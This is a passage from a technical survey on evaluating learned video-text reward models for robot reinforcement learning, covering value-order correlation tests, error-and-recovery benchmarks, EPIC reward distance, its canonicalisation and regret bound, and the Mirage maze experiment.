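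*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that penalises scores that only track elapsed time. It plays a successful video forwards and then backwards as one sequence, so the score should rise and then fall. Its measure, Cycle-VOC, averages the rank correlations between the score and the correct frame order in the two halves. A score that simply rises with time gets 1 in the first half and −1 in the second, for an average of 0. A reward that scores each frame separately must get the same result in both directions. The original LIV model, a contrastive model of this kind, scored 0.08 on both VOC and Cycle-VOC.

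Among generative models, the gap between VOC and Cycle-VOC could be large. TOPReward with the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL had a VOC of 0.94 and a Cycle-VOC of 0.25. If its correlation in the forward half was the same as in the ordinary test, its correlation in the reversed half was about −0.43, so the score mostly kept rising while the task was being undone. GPT-6.1 Sol, prompted to lower its estimate after a setback, had a VOC of 0.99 and a Cycle-VOC of 0.96.

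The wording of TOPReward's prompt may cause some of its trouble. The prompt is about whether the video shows a trajectory that completes the task, and a video in which a drawer closes and then opens again arguably does. Reversed playback is also an artificial kind of setback because, as Liang and colleagues point out, real setbacks such as dropping an object happen forwards in time.

### What the TOPReward evaluation adds

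Chen and colleagues, who developed TOPReward, warn that VOC alone does not show whether a reward depends on the instruction. Annotators divided each successful episode into subtasks and marked when each subtask began and ended, which gives a reference curve for progress. Chen and colleagues also compared the scores with that curve using Kendall's tau, which counts correctly and incorrectly ordered pairs; Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relation is to a straight line; and mean absolute error. The results below cover 497 successful episodes of 113 real-robot tasks.

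| Method and model | VOC | Kendall | Pearson | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Generative Value Learning, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The extra columns separate some models. Robometer and the larger TOPReward model order frames about equally well, but Robometer's values are closer to the reference. However, a reward that tracked only elapsed time could also score well on every column, because the annotated subtasks follow a fixed order and the reference curve never falls.

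The error column also needs careful reading because Chen and colleagues first rescale each episode's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This has almost no effect on the correlations, but it changes the error. It also requires the scores for the whole episode, so an agent that receives rewards as it acts gets the original score instead.

A published VOC reflects both the model and its prompt, and even a small change to the prompt can alter it. When Chen and colleagues formatted the same question as a chat message, the 8B model's average VOC on three of the robot datasets fell from 0.945 to 0.500.

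To test whether the instruction mattered, TOPReward scored the same successful videos with the right instruction and with instructions from other tasks. The average log-probability of "True" was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with a wrong one, or roughly 19% and 0.6% as probabilities. A reward that tracked only elapsed time would give both instructions the same score. But instructions from other tasks are easy to reject. Liu and colleagues used a harder test, in which the right instruction had to score higher than four altered versions that each changed only the object, the action, the placement or a constraint. This happened for 31% of videos when TOPReward used the 8B model and 26% when it used the 32B model, compared with 20% expected from random ranking.

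Chen and colleagues also ran a test that included failures, with 150 successful and 129 failed attempts. They scored each attempt by combining the rise in the model's preference for "True" over "False" from the start of the video to the end with its answer to a direct yes-or-no question about the whole video. The combined score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.939 for the 8B model and 0.965 for the 32B model.

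The ordinary TOPReward score did far worse on harder episodes. Liang and colleagues collected failed episodes in which the robot made the right motion without the right effect, or put an object in the wrong place. At least half of these scored as high as the median completed episode of the same task. Among attempts at a single task, the one with the highest TOPReward score was the most complete less often than expected by chance.

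### Errors and recovery

VOC also penalizes a reward that correctly drops during a setback. In the first five-frame example, the score dipped in the third frame. If the drawer slipped open at that moment, the dip was correct, but VOC was only 0.9. The clock, which doesn't register the slip, gets 1.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, therefore compare scores with a target that can fall. Their dataset, ReSTEP, contains 3,156 episodes of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages of each episode and any errors, such as dropped objects and grasps that closed on nothing. The target rises steadily within a stage. During an error of $L$ frames it falls at each frame by

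$$\beta = \min\!\left(\alpha,\ \frac{v}{L}\right),$$

where $v$ is the progress just before the error and $\alpha$ is the rate at which it had been rising. After the error the target climbs again to reach the planned value at the end of the stage. The measure is the rank correlation between this target and the model's scores, which equals VOC when an episode has no errors.

The falling line is a convention that gets the direction right but not necessarily the speed. Dropping a bottle may undo all the progress in an instant, but the target never falls faster than it had been rising.

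Wang and colleagues compared two models trained for these tasks, their own REMORA and an earlier one called SARM. On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test episodes contained errors, SARM had the higher rank correlation (0.978 against 0.959) and REMORA the lower mean absolute error (0.033 against 0.035). On the parcel task, REMORA reached a rank correlation of 0.999, but only one of the 196 test episodes contained an error, so this measure was nearly equivalent to VOC. Even in the bottle recordings, errors take up only about 2% of the frames, so a model could miss many of them with little effect on the average. Every episode in the dataset also ends in success, so the benchmark does not test how a score behaves when the robot never recovers.

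Liang and colleagues counted rises and falls in progress separately, on recordings that include failures. None of the 27 evaluators tracked falls reliably. GPT-6.1 Sol, given the frames in order, had the best balance of precision and recall on falls. Of the falls it reported, 74% were real, but it caught only 24% of all falls. RoboReward's 4B model caught 4%. RoboReward and the progress version of Large Reward Models mostly left their scores unchanged.

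### Which dense reward?

A reward that tracks only elapsed time is unlikely to score well on pairwise accuracy, but the measure depends on the dense reward used as the reference, and Meta-World's has changed. *Meta-World+* reports that the benchmark's designers created the first set of rewards, V1, by writing a function for the pick-and-place task and adapting it to the other tasks. A second set, V2, later replaced V1. For pick-and-place, the V1 reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 on success, while the V2 reward ranges from 0 to 10.

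The change of scale does not affect pairwise accuracy or any rank correlation, but the change of design does. V1 rewards a fixed sequence of motions, including lifting the gripper high enough to clear any wall, whereas V2's designers tried to avoid rewarding motions that the goal does not require. V1 can therefore give a higher reward when the object is held high than when it is held low but nearer the goal, and V2 can do the reverse. V1 also depends on a record of whether the gripper has already closed on the object, so two identical images can have different true rewards, and no score based on a single image can match both.

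If two versions of the hand-written reward order a share $q$ of the pairs differently, a video-text reward's pairwise accuracy can differ by up to $q$ between them. If $q$ is 10%, the triplet loss's 68.9% could be anywhere from 58.9% to 78.9% under the other version. Roy and colleagues do not say which version they used. The "v3" in their task names does not identify it, because *Meta-World+* lets users select either V1 or V2 and adds no third reward. Their comparison of the six objectives is less affected, since they tested all six against the same labels. Comparing their percentages with another paper's is unsafe unless both papers specify the version.

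A hand-written dense reward can also be a poor guide to success. *Meta-World+* reports that for some tasks, optimising V1 never produced a policy with a high success rate. PaCo, a multi-task method, succeeded 26.2% of the time when trained on ten tasks with V1 and 73.6% with V2. *TimeRewarder* (2025), which learns a reward from videos of successes without using text, led to better policies than the environment's own dense reward on nine tasks. Disagreement with a hand-written reward therefore doesn't always mean that the learned reward is worse.

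### What expert videos leave out

VOC on expert videos cannot test how a reward treats behavior that the videos don't show. An expert who closes a drawer reaches for it, pushes it shut and stops. An agent that had found a way to earn reward without finishing the task would do things like hover at the handle for a minute, go through the motion without touching anything, or close the drawer and pull it open again.

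In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) checked a CLIP-based reward on 18 steps between frames, all from successful simulated episodes. The reward rose on 13 of the steps, but it rose at every step in only two of the six episodes. Their formula subtracts a penalty for resembling the first frame, reasoning that training episodes always move forward from the initial state. But many changes to the picture reduce that penalty, including an arm swinging in front of the camera, and the check included no steps where the picture changed without progress on the task.

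Many reward models are trained on time labels, which set progress at frame $t$ of a $T$-frame video to $t/T$. Over any $k$ frames, the label rises by $k/T$, whatever the robot does. *UR-VC* (2026) points out that such labels cannot distinguish an action that helps from one that stalls or undoes earlier work. *TimeRewarder* warns that models trained only on successes encounter unfamiliar behaviour once an agent starts exploring, and may overrate failures.

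Such behaviour is easy to find outside expert videos, and a score that tracked only elapsed time would keep rising through it. In one recording that *Event2Reward* (2026) describes, a robot told to put everything on the table into a box makes no progress for 26 seconds while it tries to grasp a fork. In another, a moka pot falls behind the stove and stays there. *Robometer* (2026) also describes robots that oscillate, stop early or smoothly carry out the wrong task.

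Liu and colleagues recorded sets of episodes that begin with the same mistake, after which the robot continues without repairing it, repairs it, or tries to and fails. A model passes an episode if its score moves in the right direction at every stage. GPT-6.1 Sol, which has a VOC of 0.99, passed 33% of the episodes, and the best model passed 39%. Several models raised the score while the robot was attempting a repair, but often didn't lower it when the repair failed. An agent trained on such a score might be rewarded for failed repairs.

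The general-purpose models that Liang and colleagues tested responded to dropped objects more often than to objects placed in the wrong spot, probably because a drop looks like a setback and a wrong placement looks like progress. The robot lost progress at least once in over half of the test episodes, but presumably none of the policies had been trained to raise any of the 27 scores.

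## How EPIC distance compares two rewards

Pairwise accuracy and VOC use only the order of the scores, but a learning agent adds up its rewards, so their sizes matter too. The sizes determine whether one large reward for shutting the drawer outweighs many small ones for hovering beside it. Two reward functions can differ at every step and still favour the same behaviour, so comparing the sizes directly doesn't work. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore such differences and measure only the differences that remain.

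### Different rewards, same best policy

Suppose the true reward for closing a drawer is 1 at every step that ends with the drawer shut, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying this reward by any positive constant multiplies every policy's return by the same constant, so the best policy stays the best.

A less obvious change is potential shaping. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, such as how far the drawer has closed. The shaped reward is

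$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ is the state before the action $a$ and $s'$ the state after it. The agent gains by reaching a state of higher potential and pays when it leaves one. Over an episode that runs from $s_0$ to $s_T$, all the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The agent has no control over where it starts, and the first term shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer. Pushing the drawer back and forth therefore earns nothing extra in the long run, and the best policy does not change.

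Gleave and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if rescaling and potential shaping turn one into the other. Equivalent rewards have the same best policies whatever the environment's physics. Equivalence is therefore stricter than sharing a best policy in one environment. In their example, a small grid with two rewards called Path and Cliff, the same route is best under both as long as every move goes where the agent intends. If the agent can slip, the best policy under Cliff is to take a small penalty and walk further from a cell where the agent would lose 4 points. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, although an agent trained in the grid without slipping would behave the same under both.

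### Canonicalisation

EPIC's first step strips out the shaping by converting each reward to a standard, or canonical, form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters are random draws. $S$ and $S'$ come independently from a chosen distribution over states, and $A$ from one over actions. Each of the three averages has a job:

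- **$-R(s,A,S')$** subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$. Shaping lowers that average by $\Phi(s)$, so subtracting it adds $\Phi(s)$ back.
- **$\gamma R(s',A,S')$** adds the discounted average reward for leaving $s'$. This contains $-\gamma\Phi(s')$, which cancels the bonus for arriving there.
- **$-\gamma R(S,A,S')$** subtracts the discounted overall average, which removes any constant that remains.

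A drawer with only two states, open and shut, makes a simple worked example. In this example, $\gamma = 0.9$, the shut state has a potential of 2 and the open state has a potential of 0, and the averages weight both states equally.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either one after canonicalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to open | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Open to shut | 1 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Shut to shut | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
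| Shut to open | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |

For the move from open to shut, the shaped reward averages 1.4 for leaving the open state, −0.6 for leaving the shut state and 0.4 overall. The canonical value is therefore $2.8 + 0.9 \times (-0.6) - 1.4 - 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.5$, the same as for the original reward.

Outside such toy cases, the averages have to be estimated from samples. Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 sampled transitions and took each average over another 32,768 samples, which required more than a billion reward evaluations. This is fast when the reward is a short formula, but a billion passes through a vision-language model would take far more compute. Even their quick version, with 4,096 of each, needed about 17 million evaluations.

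### Pearson distance

The second step correlates the two canonical rewards and turns the correlation $\rho$ into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho\big(C(R),\,C(\hat R)\big)}{2}}.$$

Pearson correlation doesn't depend on the scale of either variable, so this step removes the effect of rescaling. The researcher computes it over a coverage distribution, the set of transitions, with their frequencies, on which to compare the rewards. (How far a small distance limits the loss from following the wrong reward depends on that choice.)

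The distance ranges from 0 for a perfect positive correlation to 1 for a perfect negative one, but it is not linear in the correlation, and a correlation of zero gives about 0.71. A reward model whose scores are unrelated to the task therefore gets about 0.71, which a reader could mistake for a middling result. *STARC* (2023), which generalises EPIC to a family of distances, gives an equivalent geometric description. Each canonical reward is a vector scaled to length 1, and the EPIC distance is half the distance between the two vectors. Uncorrelated rewards are at right angles, which puts them about 0.71 apart on this measure.

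In the drawer example, the original and shaped rewards have a plain correlation of 0.81 over the four moves, which gives a distance of 0.31. After canonicalisation, the distance is 0.

### Comparing whole episodes instead

Because an agent maximises its return, another way to compare two rewards is to sum each one over every recorded episode and take the Pearson distance between the two sets of returns. Gleave and colleagues call this episode return correlation and use it as a baseline. It needs no canonicalisation if every episode starts in the same state and runs for long enough, because shaping then changes every return by about the same amount.

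Episode return correlation fails when the starting state varies, as it does in most robot tasks. The leftover term $-\Phi(s_0)$ then differs between episodes and looks like a disagreement between the rewards. Gleave and colleagues tested this on a simulated point that starts at a random position on a line and moves towards the middle. Episode return correlation put two equivalent rewards at a distance of 0.56, whereas EPIC put them below 0.001. The distance can also be too small. If two unrelated rewards share one large potential that varies between starting states, their returns rise and fall together, and the distance shrinks towards 0.

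The episode-level measure captured a similarity between rewards that EPIC missed. Gleave and colleagues compared rewards for running with rewards for backflipping on a simulated one-legged robot. The EPIC distance was about 0.71 for every such pair, but the episode-level distance was smaller when both rewards favoured the same direction of travel, presumably because running forwards and flipping forwards share much of the same movement. The researchers still advise against using episode returns alone.

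### When only the state reached matters

A CLIP reward of the kind that Rocamonde and colleagues used scores one image, so it depends only on the state the agent has just reached. So does a label that says whether that state is a goal state. For such rewards, they showed that canonicalisation does almost nothing. All three averages in the formula reduce to the same number, the mean reward. The two multiplied by $\gamma$ have opposite signs, so they cancel and only one subtraction remains:

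$$C(R)(s') = R(s') - \mathbb{E}[R(S')].$$

Subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation, so EPIC distance is then the square-root formula applied to the plain correlation between score and label. This also avoids the billion evaluations, since the model has to score each image only once.

With a label of 1 for goal states and 0 for the rest, the correlation has a simple form:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_{\text{label}}}{\sigma_{\text{score}}}\,\big(\bar s_{\text{goal}} - \bar s_{\text{non-goal}}\big), \qquad \sigma_{\text{label}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

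Here $p$ is the share of frames that show the goal, the two $\bar s$ are the mean scores on goal and non-goal frames, and $\sigma_{\text{score}}$ is the standard deviation of the scores over all frames together. (The lemma that Rocamonde and colleagues print writes the two means as integrals without dividing by the share of frames in each group. The last line of their proof has the correct form.)

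Suppose half the frames show the goal, the mean scores are 0.30 and 0.26, and the standard deviation is 0.03. Then $\sigma_{\text{label}}$ is 0.5, and

$$\rho = \frac{0.5}{0.03} \times 0.04 \approx 0.67, \qquad D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-0.67}{2}} \approx 0.41.$$

The gap of 0.04 is large relative to the spread of scores. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of the same width, a random goal frame would outscore a random non-goal frame about 90% of the time. Many non-goal frames would still score above 0.30, and an agent maximizing reward would seek them out.

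The distance also depends on $p$, the share of frames that show the goal. If the two means and the spread within each group stay the same but only 5% of the frames show the goal, the correlation falls to 0.36 and the distance rises to 0.56, even though the model gives every image the same score as before. Two published distances are therefore hard to compare unless both papers report $p$.

A yes-or-no label also keeps the EPIC distance above zero for any score that measures partial progress. For example, a score might rise evenly from 0 to 1 as the drawer closes, on frames spread evenly over that range, with the top half counted as goal frames. It ranks every goal frame above every non-goal frame, so its AUROC is 1, but its correlation with the label is only 0.87 and its EPIC distance is 0.26. This distance can partly reflect a real difference between the rewards, because a reward for being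 nearly finished can favour different behaviour from a reward for being finished. An agent might stop just short, for instance, if the last push risks undoing the rest. Still, an excellent progress score may have a distance of 0.26 from a binary label.

### The kneeling experiment

Rocamonde and colleagues used this shortcut in 2023 to test whether larger CLIP models make better rewards. The task was to get a simulated humanoid to kneel, as described by the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling". They compared four models, from smallest to largest: RN50, ViT-L-14, ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14. They measured the EPIC distance between each model's scores and human labels on a fixed set of images. They also trained agents on each model's reward, with two random seeds. A person judged the agents' episodes, and an episode counted as a success if the humanoid knelt for at least half of the time steps.

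The EPIC distance fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. The correction described earlier, which uses a neutral sentence to project out part of the image embedding, reduced the distance further, most of all for the small models. Success after training instead jumped from 0% for the three smallest models to 100% for the largest.

The distance ranked the largest model first, and that was the only model that worked. But the distance curve was smooth and didn't show where success would begin, a point that Rocamonde and colleagues say is hard to predict. Someone who had tested only the first three models would have seen the distance improve steadily while the success rate did not improve.

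Part of the reason may be that the images came from checkpoints (saved copies of the agent at different stages of training) of the run that earned the highest CLIP reward with the largest model. One of the researchers labelled each image as kneeling or not. This is a fairly demanding test of the largest model, because the images include poses that an agent learned from its own reward. If that agent had settled into a high-scoring crouch instead of kneeling, the crouch would have been in the data and would have raised the distance. The distances for the three smaller models only reflect how they score poses from the largest model's agent. If an agent trained on ViT-H-14 learned a pose that only ViT-H-14 rates highly, the labelled set may not have contained it.

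The success figures are also coarse. They come from two seeds and one task, and the half-the-time threshold counts a humanoid that kneels for a quarter of each episode as a complete failure. The success rate did jump from 0% to 100%, but the underlying behaviour could have changed somewhat more gradually.

### What changes for video

Rocamonde and colleagues left video encoders to future work, and the shortcut does not automatically apply to them. EPIC compares functions of one transition, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. The reward in *MineDojo* depends on the latest 16 frames. With such a reward, two episodes can reach the same arrangement of arm and drawer by different routes and get different scores, so the arrangement alone does not determine the score.

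Treating the clip itself as the state solves this. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) does so by defining a state as a stack of consecutive images. If the reward depends only on the clip just completed, canonicalisation again subtracts a constant, and EPIC is again a plain correlation. The following consequences are inferred from the formulas, not from experiments on video-text rewards.

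The labels have to describe clips, so someone must decide whether a clip counts as a goal state when the drawer shuts in its last frame, or only when it is shut throughout. Neighbouring clips are nearly the same, since two consecutive 16-frame windows share 15 frames. A thousand clips cut from ten episodes therefore contain far less independent evidence than a thousand separate images.

EPIC also treats some rewards as identical that train agents differently. One such pair is the raw match probability $P$ in *MineDojo* and the change in $P$ that replaced it to stop agents from staring at a target. With the clip as the state and $\gamma$ below 1, the new reward can be written as

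$$P(s') - P(s) = (1-\gamma)\,P(s') + \big[\gamma P(s') - P(s)\big],$$

which is the old reward, rescaled and shaped. The EPIC distance between them is exactly 0. In an endless episode with a perfect learning algorithm, the two would have the same best policies. Real agents learn from short episodes and often get stuck on mediocre behaviour, and EPIC contains no information about which reward makes that more likely.

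RoboCLIP, from Sontakke and colleagues, is the extreme case because it scores the whole episode once, at the end, so the state would have to be the entire video so far. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, half of them succeed, and the model gives every finished episode a score of 10 whether or not the drawer closed. Over all steps, the correlation with a success label given at the end is 0.71, and the EPIC distance is 0.38. This reward cannot distinguish success from failure, yet its distance is lower, and so better, than the 0.41 in the worked example above. The agreement comes from the 99 steps per episode on which both rewards are zero. For a reward like this, the comparison should include only final steps, which amounts to correlating episode returns.

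### Impossible footage

The shortcut requires both rewards to depend only on the state reached, and some rewards don't. For example, a generative model might judge whether an action helped by comparing the footage before and after it. Canonicalisation then needs the model's score for a clip followed by another clip drawn at random. A drawer could be wide open in one frame and shut in the next, with the arm on the other side of the table. Nobody knows how such a video should be scored, and the model has probably never encountered one.

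Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, raised this objection for learned rewards in general. Their example is a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward gives arbitrary values to such impossible transitions, and in their experiments on navigation and a robot arm, these values could make EPIC ineffective. Gleave and colleagues had counted EPIC's use of impossible transitions as an advantage, since a transition that is impossible in training may become possible after deployment. That argument is reasonable for a hand-written formula, which means the same thing everywhere, but much weaker for a neural network.

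The replacement that Wulfe and colleagues propose, DARD, draws the next states from a model of the environment instead of at random:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $S'$ is a state that could follow $s$, and $S''$ one that could follow $s'$. For a reward that depends only on the state reached, the two terms with $\gamma$ cancel, which leaves $R(s') - \mathbb{E}[R(S') \mid s]$. This is how much better the step turned out than a typical step from the same place. It is a harder test than EPIC's, because a score can separate shut drawers from open ones and still be useless for choosing between two small movements of the hand. For a video-text reward, it would require footage of several alternative actions from the same moment. A simulator can produce that, while a fixed set of recordings cannot.

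Missing transitions cause problems even when they are possible. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a grid with 100 cells, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. Averages that should cover all 10,000 then use only a small, unrepresentative subset. Their distance, SRRD, adds further averages to compensate. They tested it on grids, games, robot data and medical records, but not on rewards computed from video and text.

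### EPIC in recent work

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances for offline evaluation when a dataset includes true rewards. Few researchers have done this for video-text rewards, and nobody seems to have applied DARD, STARC or SRRD to them. The closest recent studies using EPIC include one on video, one on single images and one on text.

In the video study, Kim and colleagues used a method called REDS, which splits a task into subtasks with a written instruction for each, such as reaching a door handle and then pulling the door. A CLIP-based model uses recent frames to identify the current subtask and score progress. They trained the model partly by minimising the EPIC distance between its scores and the number of the current subtask, then reported the distance on new rollouts. The table compares REDS with the best of three rewards learned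 by other methods and adds the correlation that each distance implies.

| Task | REDS distance | Implied correlation | Best other distance | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door opening | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Pushing | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Peg insertion | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Sweeping | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Furniture leg | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

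ORIL, one of the other methods, scored between 0.70 and 0.71 on every task, which means its rewards had almost no correlation with the reference.

The impressive furniture result is measured against a different reference from the other results. For the first four tasks, which are from Meta-World, the reference is the hand-written dense reward. For the furniture leg, it is the subtask number, which REDS learned to match. That number also rises with time whenever a robot works through the steps in order. If every rollout completed five subtasks of equal length, a reward that measured only elapsed time would have a distance of just 0.10.

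Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, measured CLIP rewards for single images. They fine-tuned the model without labels, using known regularities of each task, such as that a pole leaning left is as good as one leaning right. The distance to the true reward fell from 0.43 to 0.28 for balancing a pole on a cart, from 0.31 to 0.23 for driving a car up a hill, from 0.34 to 0.31 for reaching with a robot arm and from 0.30 to 0.26 for turning a cube in a robot hand. The starting distances are not typical of CLIP, because Koussios and colleagues had first trained each model on the true reward until it could partly solve the task. For the pole, the true reward they list penalises the speed at which the pole rotates. A single image, unlike a video clip, doesn't show speed, which may be one reason why the pole's starting distance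 was the largest.

For most of these tasks, half of the images came from random actions and half from a policy trained on the true reward. None came from agents trained on the CLIP reward, so the images may lack poses that only such an agent would seek out. Koussios and colleagues left out the humanoid because it has no well-defined true reward.

*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the correlation formula from Rocamonde and colleagues for agents that act in text-based environments. It computes a distance for each of 2,454 trajectories and averages them. Like VOC, this average does not measure how scores compare between trajectories.

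A large distance does not always mean that a reward trains agents badly. REDS was further from Meta-World's hand-written reward on the pushing task than on any other task in the table, with a correlation of only 0.42. Yet agents trained on REDS learned to push better than agents trained on the hand-written reward.

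## What a small reward distance does and does not guarantee

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance between a substitute reward and the true reward limits regret, the true return an agent loses by following the best policy for the substitute instead of the best policy for the true reward. But the limit depends on which situations the comparison covered, and it is hard to cover enough of them for a video-text reward. A small distance therefore may not show that an agent trained on such a reward will do the task.

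### The regret bound

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true reward $R$, $\hat\pi$ the best policy for the substitute $\hat R$, and $G_R(\pi)$ the expected true return of a policy. If there are finitely many states and actions, then

$$G_R(\pi^*) - G_R(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R).$$

The left side is the regret. On the right, $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward, the square root of its mean square over the coverage distribution. The bound includes it because doubling every true reward doubles the regret but leaves the EPIC distance unchanged. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ accounts for loss accumulating over time. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100, the discounted return from earning 1 at every step forever.

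$K$ connects the coverage distribution $\mathcal D$ to what the two policies do. It must be large enough that

$$K\,\mathcal D(s,a,s') \;\ge\; \mathcal D_\pi(t,s,a,s')$$

for every transition and every time step $t$, where $\mathcal D_\pi$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ makes the transition at that step. The condition applies to both $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$. If $\hat\pi$ makes some transition 50 times as often as the coverage distribution contains it, $K$ is at least 50.

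The proof starts from the fact that a policy's returns under two rewards differ by at most the average gap between the rewards on that policy's transitions, summed over time. EPIC measures the gap on the coverage distribution instead, so the proof multiplies by $K$ to allow for the worst mismatch between that distribution and the policy's own. The substitute reward can give $\pi^*$ too low a return and $\hat\pi$ too high a return, which doubles the bound. Converting EPIC distance to an average gap contributes another factor of 2, and undoing the canonicalisation contributes a factor of up to 4, which gives 16 in total.

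In practice the bound is loose. Suppose an agent earns a true reward of 1 at every step when the drawer is shut, so it can lose at most 100. Half of the coverage frames show a shut drawer, so $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is about 0.71. A good policy keeps the drawer shut for all its later steps, so $K$ is at least 2. For an EPIC distance of 0.41, the bound on the loss is over 900, which is more than the agent can lose. The bound falls below 100 only when the distance is under 0.044, which requires a correlation above 0.996.

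For rewards that depend only on the state reached, the same proof gives a tighter bound. Canonicalisation then only subtracts the mean, so the standard deviation of the true reward (0.5 here) can replace $4\lVert R\rVert_2$. If $K$ is 2, the bound becomes informative at a distance of 0.25, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.875.

*STARC* also points out that the theorem's conversion from EPIC distance to an average gap works only if the coverage distribution draws the two states of a transition independently, as canonicalisation does. In real rollouts the two states are correlated, since an open drawer is usually still open a moment later. Rewards that depend only on the state reached avoid this problem, as long as the mean that canonicalisation subtracts is also computed over the coverage frames.

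### How large K can get

A uniform coverage distribution keeps $K$ below the number of conceivable transitions, $|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|$. That number is 50,000 for a grid of 100 cells with five actions, and astronomically large for camera footage. If one of the two policies makes a transition that the coverage distribution never contains, no value of $K$ is large enough, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

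Calculating $K$ also requires knowing how $\hat\pi$ behaves, which means training an agent on the substitute reward, the step EPIC was meant to avoid. Gleave and colleagues recommend a coverage distribution that is broad but limited to plausible transitions, because including impossible ones leaves less probability for the rest and raises $K$.

Continuous spaces, such as the positions of a robot arm, need a different theorem. A policy may follow one exact path, which has zero probability under a continuous coverage distribution, so the reward on that path could take any value without changing the distance. The continuous version of the bound therefore assumes that neither reward changes faster than some rate $L$ as the situation changes. Instead of $K$ alone, it uses a measure of how far the coverage distribution's probability would have to move to match the policy's. For a neural network,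 $L$ can be very large, because a small change to an image can change the output sharply.

The bound also does not imply that a large distance leads to high regret. If the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same expected return and regret is zero, however far apart the two rewards are.

### The Mirage experiment

Gleave and colleagues built a reward, called Mirage, to exploit the dependence on coverage. They tested it in a simulated maze where a point has to travel around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than the true reward is at the goal. This state is far from the starting point and on the other side of the wall. A random policy rarely reaches it, and an expert heading for the goal is even less likely to.

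They compared Mirage with rewards learned by more common methods. One network was trained by regression on the true reward's values, and another on comparisons of which of two short trajectories had the higher true return. Two more rewards came from AIRL, which learns a reward and a policy together from expert demonstrations. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000, for three coverage distributions. The last column gives the true return of policies trained from scratch on each reward, averaged over nine runs.

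| Reward | Random behaviour | Expert behaviour | Mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

On expert behaviour, Mirage's measured distance from the true reward is 0.05, which is estimation error and no larger than the true reward's measured distance from itself. On random behaviour, Mirage's distance is about half that of the regression reward. These distances are multiplied by 1000, so 17.0 means 0.017, which implies a correlation of 0.9994. Yet policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst reward in the table, while policies trained on the regression reward nearly matched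 those trained on the true one.

The 95% interval for Mirage under random behaviour is wide, from 3.5 to 35.2, probably because the estimate depends on how many sampled transitions land near the mirage. The whole interval is still below the regression reward's, which runs from 35.5 to 36.1.

The mixture switches between the expert and the random policy with a probability of 5% at each step. The expert takes the point around the wall, and the random policy can then move it off the path to the goal, so some episodes pass near the mirage. On this coverage distribution, Mirage's distance rises to 397, close to the state-only AIRL reward's distance. The distances now separate the rewards that trained good policies from those that did not.

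The mixture worked because it visits the place where the mirage is. The researchers also tried four deliberately bad coverage distributions, and on all of them Mirage looked closer to the true reward than the regression reward did. One confined the point to a tiny square away from the goal, another sent it to the opposite corner, and the other two combined states at random into transitions that are mostly impossible. One of these drew positions and velocities from a wide bell curve, but the wide coverage didn't help because most of it went to impossible transitions, and Mirage's distance was still only 0.06, against 398 for the regression reward.

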